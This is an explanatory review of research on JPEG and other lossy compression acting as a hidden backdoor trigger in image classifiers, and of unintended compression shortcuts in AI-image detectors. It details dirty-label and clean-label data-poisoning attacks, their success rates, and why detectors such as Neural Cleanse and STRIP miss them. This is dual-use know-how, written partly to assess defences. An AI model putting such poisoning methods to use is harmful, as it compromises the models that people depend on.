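# Image-compression artefacts as hidden triggers, and whether re-encoding defences can be verified

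## What do lossy compression and a backdoor trigger do?

Lossy image compression makes a picture file smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. JPEG is the most familiar method, and cameras, phones and websites use it routinely. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern or property, called the trigger. The faint marks that compression leaves in an image can act as a trigger, and compressing an image again can damage other kinds of trigger.

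A traffic-sign model with a backdoor might correctly classify a photograph of a stop sign stored in a lossless file, which preserves every pixel exactly. Given a JPEG copy that looks the same to a person, it would classify the sign as "speed limit 110 km/h". *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this example in a diagram of its attack. To carry out the attack, the researchers took a collection of German traffic signs in lossless files, compressed copies of some training images, and labelled those copies as one chosen class. With 5% of the training images altered in this way, the model still classified 97% of the untouched test images correctly, and it put practically all of the compressed ones in the chosen class. The trigger was ordinary JPEG compression, so the attackers didn't have to design a special pattern.

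### JPEG, step by step

A codec pairs an encoder, which turns pixels into a compact file, with a matching decoder, which turns the file back into pixels. Most images reach a JPEG encoder as three numbers per pixel, from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The encoder converts these into a brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which measure how far the blue and the red differ from the brightness. The usual formula for brightness is Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. The JPEG standard, the International Telecommunication Union's *Information Technology* (1992), leaves the choice of colour space to the application, but Y, Cb and Cr are commonly used.

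People see fine differences in brightness much better than fine differences in colour, so the encoder can store colour at a lower resolution. It typically keeps one Cb and one Cr value for each square of 2×2 pixels. Each square then needs six numbers, four for brightness and two for colour, instead of twelve.

Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero. Where the width or height of the image is not a multiple of eight, ITU recommends repeating the last column or line to fill the block. To each block the encoder applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

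S(v,u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(y,x) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here s(y,x) is the value in row y and column x, both sums run from 0 to 7, and C equals 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. Each result, called a DCT coefficient, is the amount of one of 64 fixed patterns of light and dark waves in the block. The index u is the number of half-waves from left to right, and v is the number from top to bottom. S(0,0) is eight times the average of the block. In a block of one even shade, the other 63 coefficients are zero, while a patch of gravel or foliage also has sizeable coefficients at high u and v. The transform by itself loses no information, because the inverse formula restores the block from its 64 coefficients.

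The loss comes from rounding. Each of the 64 positions has its own quantisation step, Q(v,u). The encoder divides each coefficient S by its step and stores the nearest whole number, round(S/Q), which the decoder multiplies by Q. If a coefficient is 37 and the step is 10, the encoder rounds 3.7 to 4 and the decoder returns 40. Every coefficient between 35 and 45 comes back as 40, and the file does not record the original value. The rounding error is at most half a step.

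Steps are larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones. A copy of libjpeg, a widely used free JPEG library, on the site of the robotics project ROS contains the standard table of steps for brightness. Its first row begins 16, 11, 10, and the entry for the finest pattern, in the opposite corner, is 99. A coefficient of 37 in that corner, divided by 99, rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears from the block. In most blocks the rounding leaves long runs of zeros, which the encoder packs into very little space without further loss. To reverse the process, the decoder multiplies the rounded values by the steps, applies the inverse transform, adds 128, limits values to the range 0 to 255, stretches the colour channels to full size and converts the result to red, green and blue.

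Most users never see the 64 steps; they choose a quality factor from 1 to 100, and the software scales the table. The graphics library Skia, which follows libjpeg here, calculates a scaling percentage by dividing 5000 by the quality if it is below 50, or by subtracting twice the quality from 200 if it is 50 or above. It multiplies every entry in the standard table by that percentage, rounds the result, and keeps it between 1 and 255. At quality 50 the percentage is 100, so the table is unchanged. The following figures are for a brightness coefficient of 37 in the third position of the first row, which represents a pattern of one full wave from left to right.

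| Quality factor | Quantisation step | Stored integer | Decoded value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 7 | 35 | −2 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 40 | +3 |
| 20 | 25 | 1 | 25 | −12 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −37 |

These errors change pixel values only slightly. An error of 3 in this coefficient changes each pixel in the block by at most half a grey level, and losing the coefficient completely at quality 5 changes each by little more than six at most. But the other 63 coefficients also have errors, and each of those spreads over the whole block too.

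JPEG quality numbers are not always comparable between programs. A JPEG file carries its own table of steps, so the decoder doesn't need a quality factor, and each program can define its own. GNOME's *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007) matches Photoshop's quality 12 to about 98 in GIMP, an image editor that uses the libjpeg scale. Yang and colleagues mostly used the default setting of Pillow, a Python image library, and found it equivalent to quality 75 in OpenCV, another library. Experimenters who report only "JPEG" don't specify how strongly they compressed the images.

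A decoded JPEG thus differs from its original in a regular way. Within each block, the coefficients sit at or very near multiples of their steps, and the finest patterns are mostly gone. There may be a slight jump between neighbouring blocks because the encoder rounded them separately, and the colour is blurrier than the brightness. The encoder uses the same table for every block of a channel, so these marks cover the entire picture. At moderate quality a person sees none of this, but a neural network receives the pixel values as numbers and can learn a regularity that runs through the whole image.

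Other codecs leave different artefacts. TV Technology's *JPEG 2000 image compression* explains that JPEG 2000 transforms an entire frame at once. It uses wavelets, which are short wave patterns at several scales, so it leaves no 8×8 grid. Google's *Compression Techniques* describes how lossy WebP predicts each block from neighbours it has already decoded and encodes only the difference. WebP also has a lossless mode, specified in Zern, Massimino and Alakuijala's *WebP Image Format*, so the file extension alone does not show whether an image has lost data. Learned codecs replace the fixed transform with neural networks.

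### How poisoned data create a backdoor

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor attack in deep learning. A BadNet performs as well as the best models on its user's training and validation images but badly on inputs the attacker chose. Attackers usually produce one by poisoning, which means altering part of the training data so that the model learns something unwanted.

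In the common notation, x is an image and y its true label. The attacker picks a transformation T, which adds the trigger, and a rule η, which gives the label that triggered images should receive. The aim is a model f with f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = η(y). An all-to-one attack sends every class to a single target class; an all-to-all attack moves each class on to the next. For a compression trigger, T is simply "compress and decode". With N clean and M poisoned images in the training set, training looks for the model parameters that minimise

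Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(T(xⱼ)), η(yⱼ))

where i runs over the clean images, j over the poisoned ones, and the loss L is large when the model gives the listed label a low probability. The victim need not know that the sum has two parts. Anyone who trains on the mixed data in the ordinary way minimises the loss over all images, and this is the loss over all images.

Both parts can be small together if the model goes by the content when the trigger is absent and by the trigger when it is present. A model that ignored the trigger would do badly on the poisoned stop signs, whose label contradicts their content, and one that called everything a speed limit would do badly on the clean ones. A large network has enough spare capacity to learn both rules, and Li and colleagues write that backdoor attackers exploit the "excessive learning ability" of such models.

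Li and colleagues order three situations by the attacker's increasing power: contributing to a dataset that others download, running the platform on which a customer trains, and delivering the finished model. The compression attack of Yang and colleagues requires only the least power, the ability to alter data.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the label, so a compressed stop sign goes into the dataset as a speed limit. Someone who checks images against labels can catch this, however faint the trigger is. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by compressing only images that already belong to the target class, such as genuine speed-limit signs, and leaving their correct labels alone. The compression marks then appear with that one label, and the model may learn to treat them as evidence for it. This connection is harder to establish because the model can reach a low loss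 using the content of the genuine signs, without the trigger. Turner and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues credit with first exploring clean-label attacks, therefore distorted the poisoned images to make their natural features less useful to the model.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two rates. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formulas. In a successful attack, both rates are high, and the high clean accuracy hides the backdoor because a buyer who tests the model on ordinary images finds nothing wrong.

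The attack success rate can be above zero even without a backdoor. If ten classes are equally common, an accurate model assigns about a tenth of the test images to each, so a researcher who does not exclude images of the target class will measure roughly 10%. Strong compression also causes ordinary mistakes because it destroys detail that the model needs, but those mistakes would normally be spread over several classes. A rate near 100% for a single class, in a model that is accurate on clean images, is hard to explain by such mistakes.

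Backdoors and adversarial examples both make a model err on an image that looks normal, but only a backdoor attacker interferes with training. The maker of an adversarial example takes a finished model and searches for a small change to the input that flips its answer, either by querying the model many times or by following its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss. The search usually starts afresh for each image. A backdoor attacker needs no search after training because the trigger is already known, and applying it can be as simple as re-saving the image. Much of the evidence about JPEG as a defence comes from adversarial examples, and success against them may not carry over to a trigger that a model has learned from thousands of training images.

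### Earlier invisible triggers and the usual test sets

The trigger in the original BadNets work was a visible patch. Later attackers spread changes thinly over the whole image, and three of their methods serve as comparisons for compression.

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly. The attacker draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points (4×4 in the main experiments), interpolates them into a smooth field, and moves the pixels to match, using the same field for every image. Nguyen and Tran found that models tended to learn stray pixel-level artefacts instead of the bend, so they also trained on randomly bent images with correct labels. This requires control over training, which someone who only supplies data does not have.

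FTrojan, introduced in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), is the backdoor attack most similar to JPEG compression. It converts the image to brightness and colour channels, applies a DCT to 32×32 blocks of the colour channels, adds a fixed amount to one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient, and transforms back. It uses both frequencies because a high-frequency change is harder to see than a middle-frequency one but easier for a smoothing filter to erase.

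*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colours in an image by cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 5. This leaves 32 possible levels instead of 256, so a pixel value of 100 becomes about 99. The attack then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique known as dithering, to avoid visible bands. JPEG also uses rounding, but it rounds frequencies rather than pixel values. When people were asked to tell triggered traffic signs from originals, they were wrong about 49.4% of the images for BppAttack and 30.9% for WaNet. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

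Most of these experiments use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of everyday objects and animals, GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. For CelebA, researchers combine three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling) into eight classes.

| Test set | Classes | Image size at the model's input | Training images | Test images | Original storage |
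|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 | uncompressed |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32×32 | 39,209 | 12,630 | lossless (PPM) |
| CelebA | 8 | 64×64 | 162,770 | 19,962 | JPEG |

The last column matters for a compression trigger because it affects what "clean" means. In CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a clean image can be one with no JPEG marks from the dataset's own files. In CelebA, every clean image has already been through JPEG, so the trigger is a further round of compression. Models without a backdoor reach only about 79% accuracy on CelebA. This also limits an all-to-all attack, where a model must in effect recognise the true class before moving on to the next, and BppAttack accordingly reached 78.7%. The images in all three sets are also small. A 32×32 picture has just 16 brightness blocks, each a quarter of the image wide, so results on these sets are weak evidence about photographs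 of several megapixels.

### Compression as trigger and as remedy

Compression can both create a trigger and remove one because it rounds coefficients to a grid of multiples. This rounding adds a regular pattern to the image, which could serve as a trigger. It also removes differences too small for the grid to represent. For example, if another trigger raises a coefficient from 37 to 39, rounding with a step of 10 turns both values into 40 and removes the trigger's contribution.

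Re-encoding defences decode an image and compress it again with a lossy codec before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues class this preprocessing as a defence that breaks the match between trigger and backdoor, so the backdoor stays in the model but the altered trigger no longer activates it. JPEG looks well suited to this because it rounds high frequencies most coarsely and, according to *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), many existing triggers leave strong artefacts there. But the same rounding also removes detail that the model uses. Zhang and Gao (2021) describe this trade-off for adversarial examples in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, where a lower quality factor removes more of the attacker's changes but reduces accuracy more on harmless images.

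Re-encoding images as a defence can also activate a backdoor that is triggered by compression. Suppose a model with such a backdoor learned from mostly lossless images, and its operator, worried about patch or warp triggers, starts re-encoding every incoming image as JPEG. This may add the artefacts that activate the backdoor to every image.

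## Can the marks of ordinary compression act as a trigger?

A model can learn the marks of ordinary compression as a trigger, at least with the small images that researchers use for such experiments. Yang and colleagues (2023) showed this with the traffic-sign attack described above, in which the attacker only alters training data. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker run the training as well, and produces a backdoor that responds to JPEG at nearly every quality setting.

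### An attack that consists of saving files

Earlier attacks required some skill. WaNet attackers had to control the training, and attackers using LIRA, another method with invisible triggers, had to train a network to generate the trigger. Yang and colleagues argue that anyone who can click "save as" can create a compression trigger without doing either. The attacker still has to get the compressed and relabelled files into somebody's training set, which may be the harder part. The researchers suggest this could happen through outsourced labelling or public datasets.

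They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CelebA and MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the three colour datasets and a smaller network on MNIST, with 300 passes through the training set for each model. The trigger was JPEG compression at Pillow's default quality, roughly 75. In the table, "one target" means an all-to-one attack, and the percentages in the column headings are the share of training images that were poisoned.

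| Test set | Clean accuracy | Success, one target, 5% | Success, one target, 1% | Success, all-to-all, 5% | Success, all-to-all, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98–99% | 99% | 88% | 95% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 81% |
| GTSRB | 97% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 73% |
| CelebA | 80% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 74% |

With a single target class, poisoning 1% of the training images was enough for the attack to work on all three colour datasets. For CIFAR-10, that is 500 images. WaNet and LIRA reach similar success rates, but with 10% of the images poisoned.

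MNIST is the exception, which may be because compression changes its images less. Duan and colleagues note that digits on a plain background contain little high-frequency information, so JPEG discards less and leaves fewer marks. MNIST images also have no colour channels to blur. With 1% poisoning, the all-to-all attack failed almost completely. The model had to learn a different wrong answer for each of the ten digits from only about 60 compressed examples per digit.

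On CelebA, by contrast, the all-to-all result of 76% is close to the ceiling set by the model's 80% accuracy on clean images.

Yang and colleagues then cut the poisoning to 0.1% of CIFAR-10, about 50 images, and varied the quality factor. The attack's success rate rose as quality fell, approaching 100% at quality 30. This fits the larger rounding errors at lower quality. The first entry in the standard brightness table, 16, becomes a step of 8 at quality 75 and 27 at quality 30, so the rounding errors can be more than three times as large. A network could easily memorise 50 images that it sees 300 times each, but that would not help it with unseen test images, so the model must have learned something that compressed images have in common.

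The model probably did not learn the exact position of the 8×8 blocks. The researchers used the training routine from Nguyen and Tran's WaNet, which randomly crops and rotates the traffic signs. Both operations shift or tilt the block edges, and the backdoor formed anyway.

Larger errors are also easier to see. Yang and colleagues found that their trigger changes pixel values more than WaNet or LIRA does, and that the change grows as quality falls. They still call it stealthy, because codecs are designed to hide their errors from people and because the sample pictures look normal. A viewer who noticed blockiness at quality 30 might not suspect an attack, because badly compressed pictures are common, and this familiarity may protect the attacker more than invisibility does.

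### Poisoning without changing labels

In the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compressed 500 pictures, a tenth of the target class, and the success rate was nearly 100% at quality 30. The dirty-label attack needed about 50 pictures for a similar result at the same quality, so the attacker needed about ten times as many images when the labels were left correct.

The attack was harder on the traffic signs in GTSRB. When the researchers compressed half of the target class, they had to lower the quality to 20 to reach nearly 100% success, but high quality settings also worked when they compressed the whole class. The poisoning rate of "approximately 10%" that their abstract gives for clean-label attacks applies to CIFAR-10, not GTSRB.

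The backdoor created by compressing the whole target class could also arise without an attacker, if one class happened to come from a source that stores JPEGs and the other classes came from sources that don't.

### From one codec to another

A backdoor trained to respond to one codec may also respond to another. Yang and colleagues trained models with JPEG as the trigger and tested them with WebP, and vice versa. The table gives the attack success rates.

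| Test set | JPEG to WebP, one target | WebP to JPEG, one target | JPEG to WebP, all-to-all | WebP to JPEG, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43% | 100% | 19% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41% | 92% | 26% | 81% |
| GTSRB | 97% | 100% | 65% | 90% |
| CelebA | 42% | 86% | 2% | 45% |

Models trained on WebP marks usually responded to JPEG marks as well, but models trained on JPEG marks responded reliably to WebP only for traffic signs. The researchers suggest that WebP preserves more of the image and leaves smaller artefacts, which are harder to learn, so a model that has learned them will also react to JPEG's coarser ones. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the codec and the size of the errors together. Testing JPEG and WebP copies with equal errors would have separated the two effects. The explanation also does not account for the MNIST result of 0% in the all-to-all attack, since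 the same direction gave 100% with one target.

Some of the lower success rates overstate the transfer if they include test images that already belong to the target class. The eight CelebA classes differ greatly in size. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a different clean-label attack on the same task, counts 46,088 of the 162,770 training images in class 0, or 28.3%. Yang and colleagues targeted this class, and if they counted test images already in it, their 42% success rate means only about a fifth of the images from other classes changed to the target. The same correction reduces 41% on CIFAR-10 to about a third. *Checkerboard* avoids the problem by calculating success only over images from other classes.

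Even partial transfer makes switching format a less reliable way to avoid a compression trigger. On GTSRB, replacing JPEG with WebP would have left the backdoor almost fully active.

### Making compression itself the condition

In the attack by Duan and colleagues, the victim pays a third party, the attacker, to train a model, so the attacker controls the data, the loss function and the training schedule. The attacker wants a model f that gives the correct label y for an image x but the target label yₜ for any JPEG copy of x. Duan and colleagues call this a conditional backdoor because changes made to an image during ordinary storage or transmission activate it, so nobody has to add a pattern.

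To make poisoned images, they run a simplified JPEG inside the training loop:

B(x) = T⁻¹(D⁻¹(Q(D(T(x)), q_Y, q_C)))

T is the colour conversion, D the DCT on 8×8 blocks, and Q the rounding to multiples of the quantisation steps. The two tables q_Y and q_C hold 64 steps each, one table for brightness and one for colour. An ordinary encoder takes these tables from the quality setting. Here they change during training, together with the parameters θ of the model, so as to reduce the combined loss

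L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(B(x)), yₜ)

The two terms cover the clean and the compressed images, as in ordinary poisoning. Training normally follows the gradient of the loss, but rounding has no useful gradient. Its graph is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so a slight change in a step usually changes nothing. The researchers replace the staircase with a sum of steep S-shaped curves that nearly match it and have a slope at every point. They can then update both sets of numbers:

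q ← q − sign(∂L/∂q), θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Each quantisation step changes by one in whichever direction lowers the loss, and must stay between 2 and 15. How far the model parameters move depends on the learning rate η.

Duan and colleagues justify the design by saying that rounding is the only step in JPEG that loses information, so a model that learns the rounding learns JPEG. This is not quite true of ordinary files, because many encoders also reduce the resolution of the colour channels, which the simplified version leaves out. The backdoor still worked when the researchers compressed clean test images with the standard JPEG algorithm at qualities from 10 to 90. On MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA, more than 97.5% of the images went to the target class at quality 90, and more than 99% did at every lower quality. Accuracy on clean images was within one percentage point of that of a model without a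 backdoor on all three datasets, for example 99.48% against 99.52% on GTSRB.

Surprisingly, the model responded even to the severe compression at the lowest quality, although it had trained only on mild compression, with steps of at most 15. At quality 10, the first entry of the standard brightness table is 80 and many others are larger.

To test whether optimising the tables mattered, the researchers trained another GTSRB model with the standard tables for quality 90. This model did just as well, with 99.27% clean accuracy and 99.99% attack success on images compressed with those tables, but it responded much more weakly to JPEG at other qualities. A poisoner who uses one setting, as Yang and colleagues did in their main experiments, therefore can't count on the backdoor working at all settings.

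But the comparison doesn't show that optimisation was the reason. Tables that change throughout training also expose the model to many kinds of rounding, and that variety alone might teach it what the different kinds have in common. Training a model with randomly chosen tables would have tested this. If random tables worked as well, an attacker without access to the training could get a similar effect by saving poisoned images at many different quality settings.

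The limits on the steps also had a large effect. The next table shows the average success rate on GTSRB images compressed at qualities from 90 to 10. Clean accuracy was about 99.3% in every case.

| Smallest step allowed | Largest step allowed | Average success on JPEG images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 99.67% |
| 2 | 45 | 84.63% |
| 2 | 75 | 82.03% |
| 5 | 15 | 33.37% |
| 8 | 15 | 29.97% |
| 11 | 15 | 23.53% |

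Raising the smallest step from 2 to 5 cut the attack's success by two thirds, and raising it further to 8 and 11 reduced it slightly more. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range, but width alone can't be the reason, because the attack was more successful with the range from 2 to 15 than with the much wider one from 2 to 75. Very small steps seem to matter independently of the range's width, but they are not sufficient, because the fixed tables for quality 90 also contain steps of 2 and 3. The mechanism is still unclear, as the evidence covers only one dataset and six settings.

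### Does only JPEG activate it?

Duan and colleagues claim that their model learns "the exact JPEG compression behavior" and not the artefacts that compression leaves. This can't be literally true, since the model receives only pixels and can detect compression only through the marks it leaves. The claim can mean that the model responds to marks that JPEG leaves at every quality and that other kinds of damage do not leave. The tests across quality factors support the part about JPEG quality. To test whether other damage has the same effect, the researchers applied JPEG 2000, colour quantisation (reducing the number of colours) and Gaussian noise to clean images, and measured how many the model assigned to the target class.

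All three gave the same rates of 9.84% on MNIST, 0.55% on GTSRB and 28.08% on CelebA. The researchers conclude that none of them activates the backdoor. If so, the rates should equal each dataset's share of test images in the target class.

The numbers fit this reading fairly well if the target was class 0, the usual choice. Zeros make up 9.87% of the MNIST training images, according to *Learn2Mix* (2024), and class 0 makes up 28.3% of the CelebA training images, as calculated above. The shares in the test sets may differ slightly. For GTSRB, 0.55% of the 12,630 test images is about 70 images. If the 43 classes were equal in size, each would have nearly 300, so the target would have to be one of the rarer signs, which is possible in an uneven dataset.

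The exact agreement is harder to explain. The CelebA model is right on only 78.6% of clean images, so it makes more than 4,000 mistakes on the 19,962 test images. Many of its answers must be close calls, and JPEG 2000, fewer colours and noise should change different ones. Yet the rate was 28.08% in all three tests, so the number of images counted in the target class differed by at most one. This could happen if the count used the true labels instead of the model's answers, or if the model received the same undamaged images each time. Duan and colleagues do not discuss the agreement. The table is compatible with a backdoor that is unaffected by these three kinds of damage, but it is weak evidence for one.

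Even sound measurements would not have justified the word "only". JPEG 2000 leaves no grid of blocks, so its artefacts are the least likely to resemble JPEG's. WebP, which builds on the VP8 video codec, works block by block and would have been a stricter test. Yang and colleagues had already found that models with a JPEG trigger sometimes respond to WebP. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which aims for visible or hidden triggers that survive compression, treats the three codecs as different cases and includes copies made with each in the poisoned data.

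### Inspecting the model

Both groups tested their models against defences designed to detect backdoors. Most of these defences date from a time when triggers were typically patches or fixed patterns, and they rely on properties that compression marks lack.

STRIP lays other images over an input and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. A patch trigger usually still works under the overlay, so answers that hardly vary are suspicious. Compression marks are very faint and spread across the whole picture, so overlaying another image disrupts them along with the content. Yang and colleagues found that backdoored models' answers varied about as much as clean models' on all four datasets. In Duan and colleagues' GTSRB model, the answers varied more for poisoned images than for clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP is meant to detect.

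Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that they serve the backdoor. Yang and colleagues' attack kept a high success rate even after heavy pruning. They believe the trigger activates the network evenly, leaving no separate group of inactive neurons to remove.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign clean images to that class. A class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others probably has a backdoor, and the method flags a model if its anomaly index is above 2. The four backdoored models of Yang and colleagues scored between 1.20 and 1.89, so the method missed all of them. The only model it flagged was a clean one, trained on GTSRB, which scored 2.31. It also did not flag the models of Duan and colleagues.

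Neural Cleanse probably fails because it looks for one pattern that works on every image. Compression rounds each coefficient up or down depending on its value, so it changes a photograph of a stop sign differently from one of a speed limit sign, and no single pattern reproduces both changes. Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that influenced an answer, fails for a related reason. It exposes a patch because the map highlights it, but Yang and colleagues obtained similar maps with and without compression.

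Attempts to repair the model did little better. I-BAU repeatedly generates small disturbances that could serve as triggers and trains the model to ignore them. After Duan and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds, their attack still succeeded on 83% of MNIST images, 90% of GTSRB images and 97.5% of CelebA images, and accuracy on clean traffic signs had fallen by almost six percentage points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that react strongly to slight changes in their weights, reduced clean accuracy more than it weakened the backdoor.

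Further training may be a more promising defence. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) built a related attack in which the encoder preserves some squares of an image better than others. Of three newer defences they tried on it, they singled out FST, a fine-tuning method, as promising. Methods that clean up the input had limited effect.

All these tests come from people proposing an attack, and the defences were not designed with compression triggers in mind. A suspicious buyer can use a much simpler check by compressing the test images and running the model again. If the model now assigns nearly all of them to one class, the backdoor is obvious. None of the inspection methods above includes this check, although it requires no access to the model's internals.

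### What each attacker has to control

In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker needs write access to a small part of the training data and, for the stronger version, to its labels. The victim chooses the network and trains it without interference. To use the backdoor, the attacker must get a compressed image to the model, which is easy where people upload files. With so little control, the attacker can't be sure how the victim will process the data. For example, traffic signs in GTSRB have different sizes, and the usual preprocessing shrinks them to 32×32 pixels. Shrinking an image after the attacker has compressed it blends neighbouring pixels and weakens the compression marks.

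The attack by Duan and colleagues requires far more access, because only a training provider can optimise the quantisation tables together with the model. But the attacker can check the backdoor before delivery and knows that it responds to JPEG at any common setting. Nobody has to deliberately add a trigger, because phones and websites routinely compress images. Duan and colleagues compare the attack to a computer worm, which attacks wherever conditions allow.

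Both attackers assume that benign images have not gone through the same compression. If every training image carried the marks, they would no longer distinguish the poisoned images. Both attacks reached 100% success on CelebA, even though its files are already JPEGs. The experimenters shrink these pictures to 64×64 pixels, which blends the old blocks into one another, so compressing them again leaves a new grid that the clean images do not have. Li, Chen and Chen point out that both attacks depend on this difference. When they compressed all images alike, success fell to between 23% and 31%.

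The assumption also has to hold when the model is in use. If customers feed it JPEGs, it will assign nearly every image to one class, and they will quickly notice. Duan and colleagues admit that ordinary users may set off the backdoor by accident and expose it before deployment. This is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants a single, well-timed failure.

Duan and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to allow larger quantisation steps during training, which makes the backdoor respond less often to JPEG. In their results, however, raising the limit from 15 to 75 only reduces the average success rate from 99.67% to 82.03%, so a buyer who tried ten compressed images would still see about eight go wrong. The second is to make the backdoor require both a secret pattern on the image and JPEG compression afterwards. They built such a version and report that it works. Ordinary JPEGs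 would no longer trigger it, so the buyer's simple test with compressed images would find nothing.

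## Can compression marks mislead a model when nobody intends it?

Compression marks can mislead a model even without an attacker. They can become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The best-documented case is detectors of AI-generated images. Developers train these detectors on photographs and generated images, and the two sets often come in different file formats.

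### Photographs as JPEGs, generated images as PNGs

GenImage, a large dataset for training and comparing such detectors, takes its photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96. The other half of GenImage comes from eight image generators and is stored as lossless PNGs. A model can separate the halves by checking for JPEG marks, without learning how generated images differ from photographs.

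*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors use these marks. The researchers trained each detector, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image classifier), on GenImage's photographs and one generator's images, then tested it on all eight generators. When they compressed the test images, accuracy averaged 53.9% at quality 95 and 50.6% at quality 60, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all the errors were generated images classified as photographs, so at quality 60 the detectors recognised only about 1% of the generated images. Some of those errors have another cause, because the detectors also did poorly on uncompressed images from unfamiliar generators.

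Compression might also have erased the traces that generators leave. To rule this out, the researchers compressed losslessly stored photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the PNG versions as real, rising to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, created the bias deliberately, which gives cleaner evidence of the cause. They trained detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, and compressed only one of the two classes at quality 80. A detector's score C(x) runs from 0 for a photograph to 1 for a generated image. If T is compression, the score shift is

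Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

and a negative shift means that compression moved the image towards "photograph". The table gives the average shift over a range of quality settings.

| Training images | Shift for photographs | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression in both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

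The direction of the shift reversed when the training data changed. This also distinguishes a bias from a simple lack of robustness. If compression only destroyed useful evidence, the scores for photographs and generated images would both move towards 0.5, from opposite directions.

Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors and found the strongest JPEG bias in AIDE, whose scores fell by more than 0.5 on average for both photographs and generated images. AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, the same combination used in one part of GenImage. The researchers also point to its reliance on frequency information, so the training data may not be the only cause. AIDE's accuracy on their main test set improved with compression, so an ordinary robustness test would have missed the problem.

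### Equalising compression and size

Image size was another shortcut in GenImage. Each generator produces images of one fixed size, from 128×128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024×1024 for Midjourney, while the photographs vary in size and are often around 450×450. ResNet-50 detectors resize every image to 224×224, which leaves marks that depend on the amount of resizing. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on. The BigGAN detector, for example, did well on most photographs but not on very small ones. There was no clear trend for Stable Diffusion, whose 512×512 images are close in size to most of the photographs.

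To remove the compression bias, the researchers kept only photographs compressed at quality 96 and applied the same setting to the generated training images. Average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images compressed at quality 95, but only from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60, so the detectors still performed poorly under strong compression.

They then also equalised image size, which was practical only for the three generators whose images were 512×512 pixels. They used photographs with sides between 450 and 550 pixels and included equal numbers of photographs and generated images in each ImageNet class. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet accuracy across all eight generators improved considerably.

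| Detector | Original training data | Equalised training data | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.68% | 82.74% | 11.06 |
| Swin-T | 74.09% | 85.83% | 11.74 |

The gain of more than 11 points came from all the changes combined. Equalising compression alone improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators only marginally. Even this small improvement surprised the researchers, because all eight parts of GenImage have the same format difference, so a detector that relied on it should already have done well on all of them. They suggest that without the shortcut the model had to learn more durable traces of generation. Alternatively, diffusion models trained on JPEGs may imitate JPEG marks. The biased detectors would then have learned to tell real marks from imitations, which may differ between generators. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

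One result got worse. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, which also generates 512×512 images. Their earlier success on Wukong probably depended partly on the shared image size.

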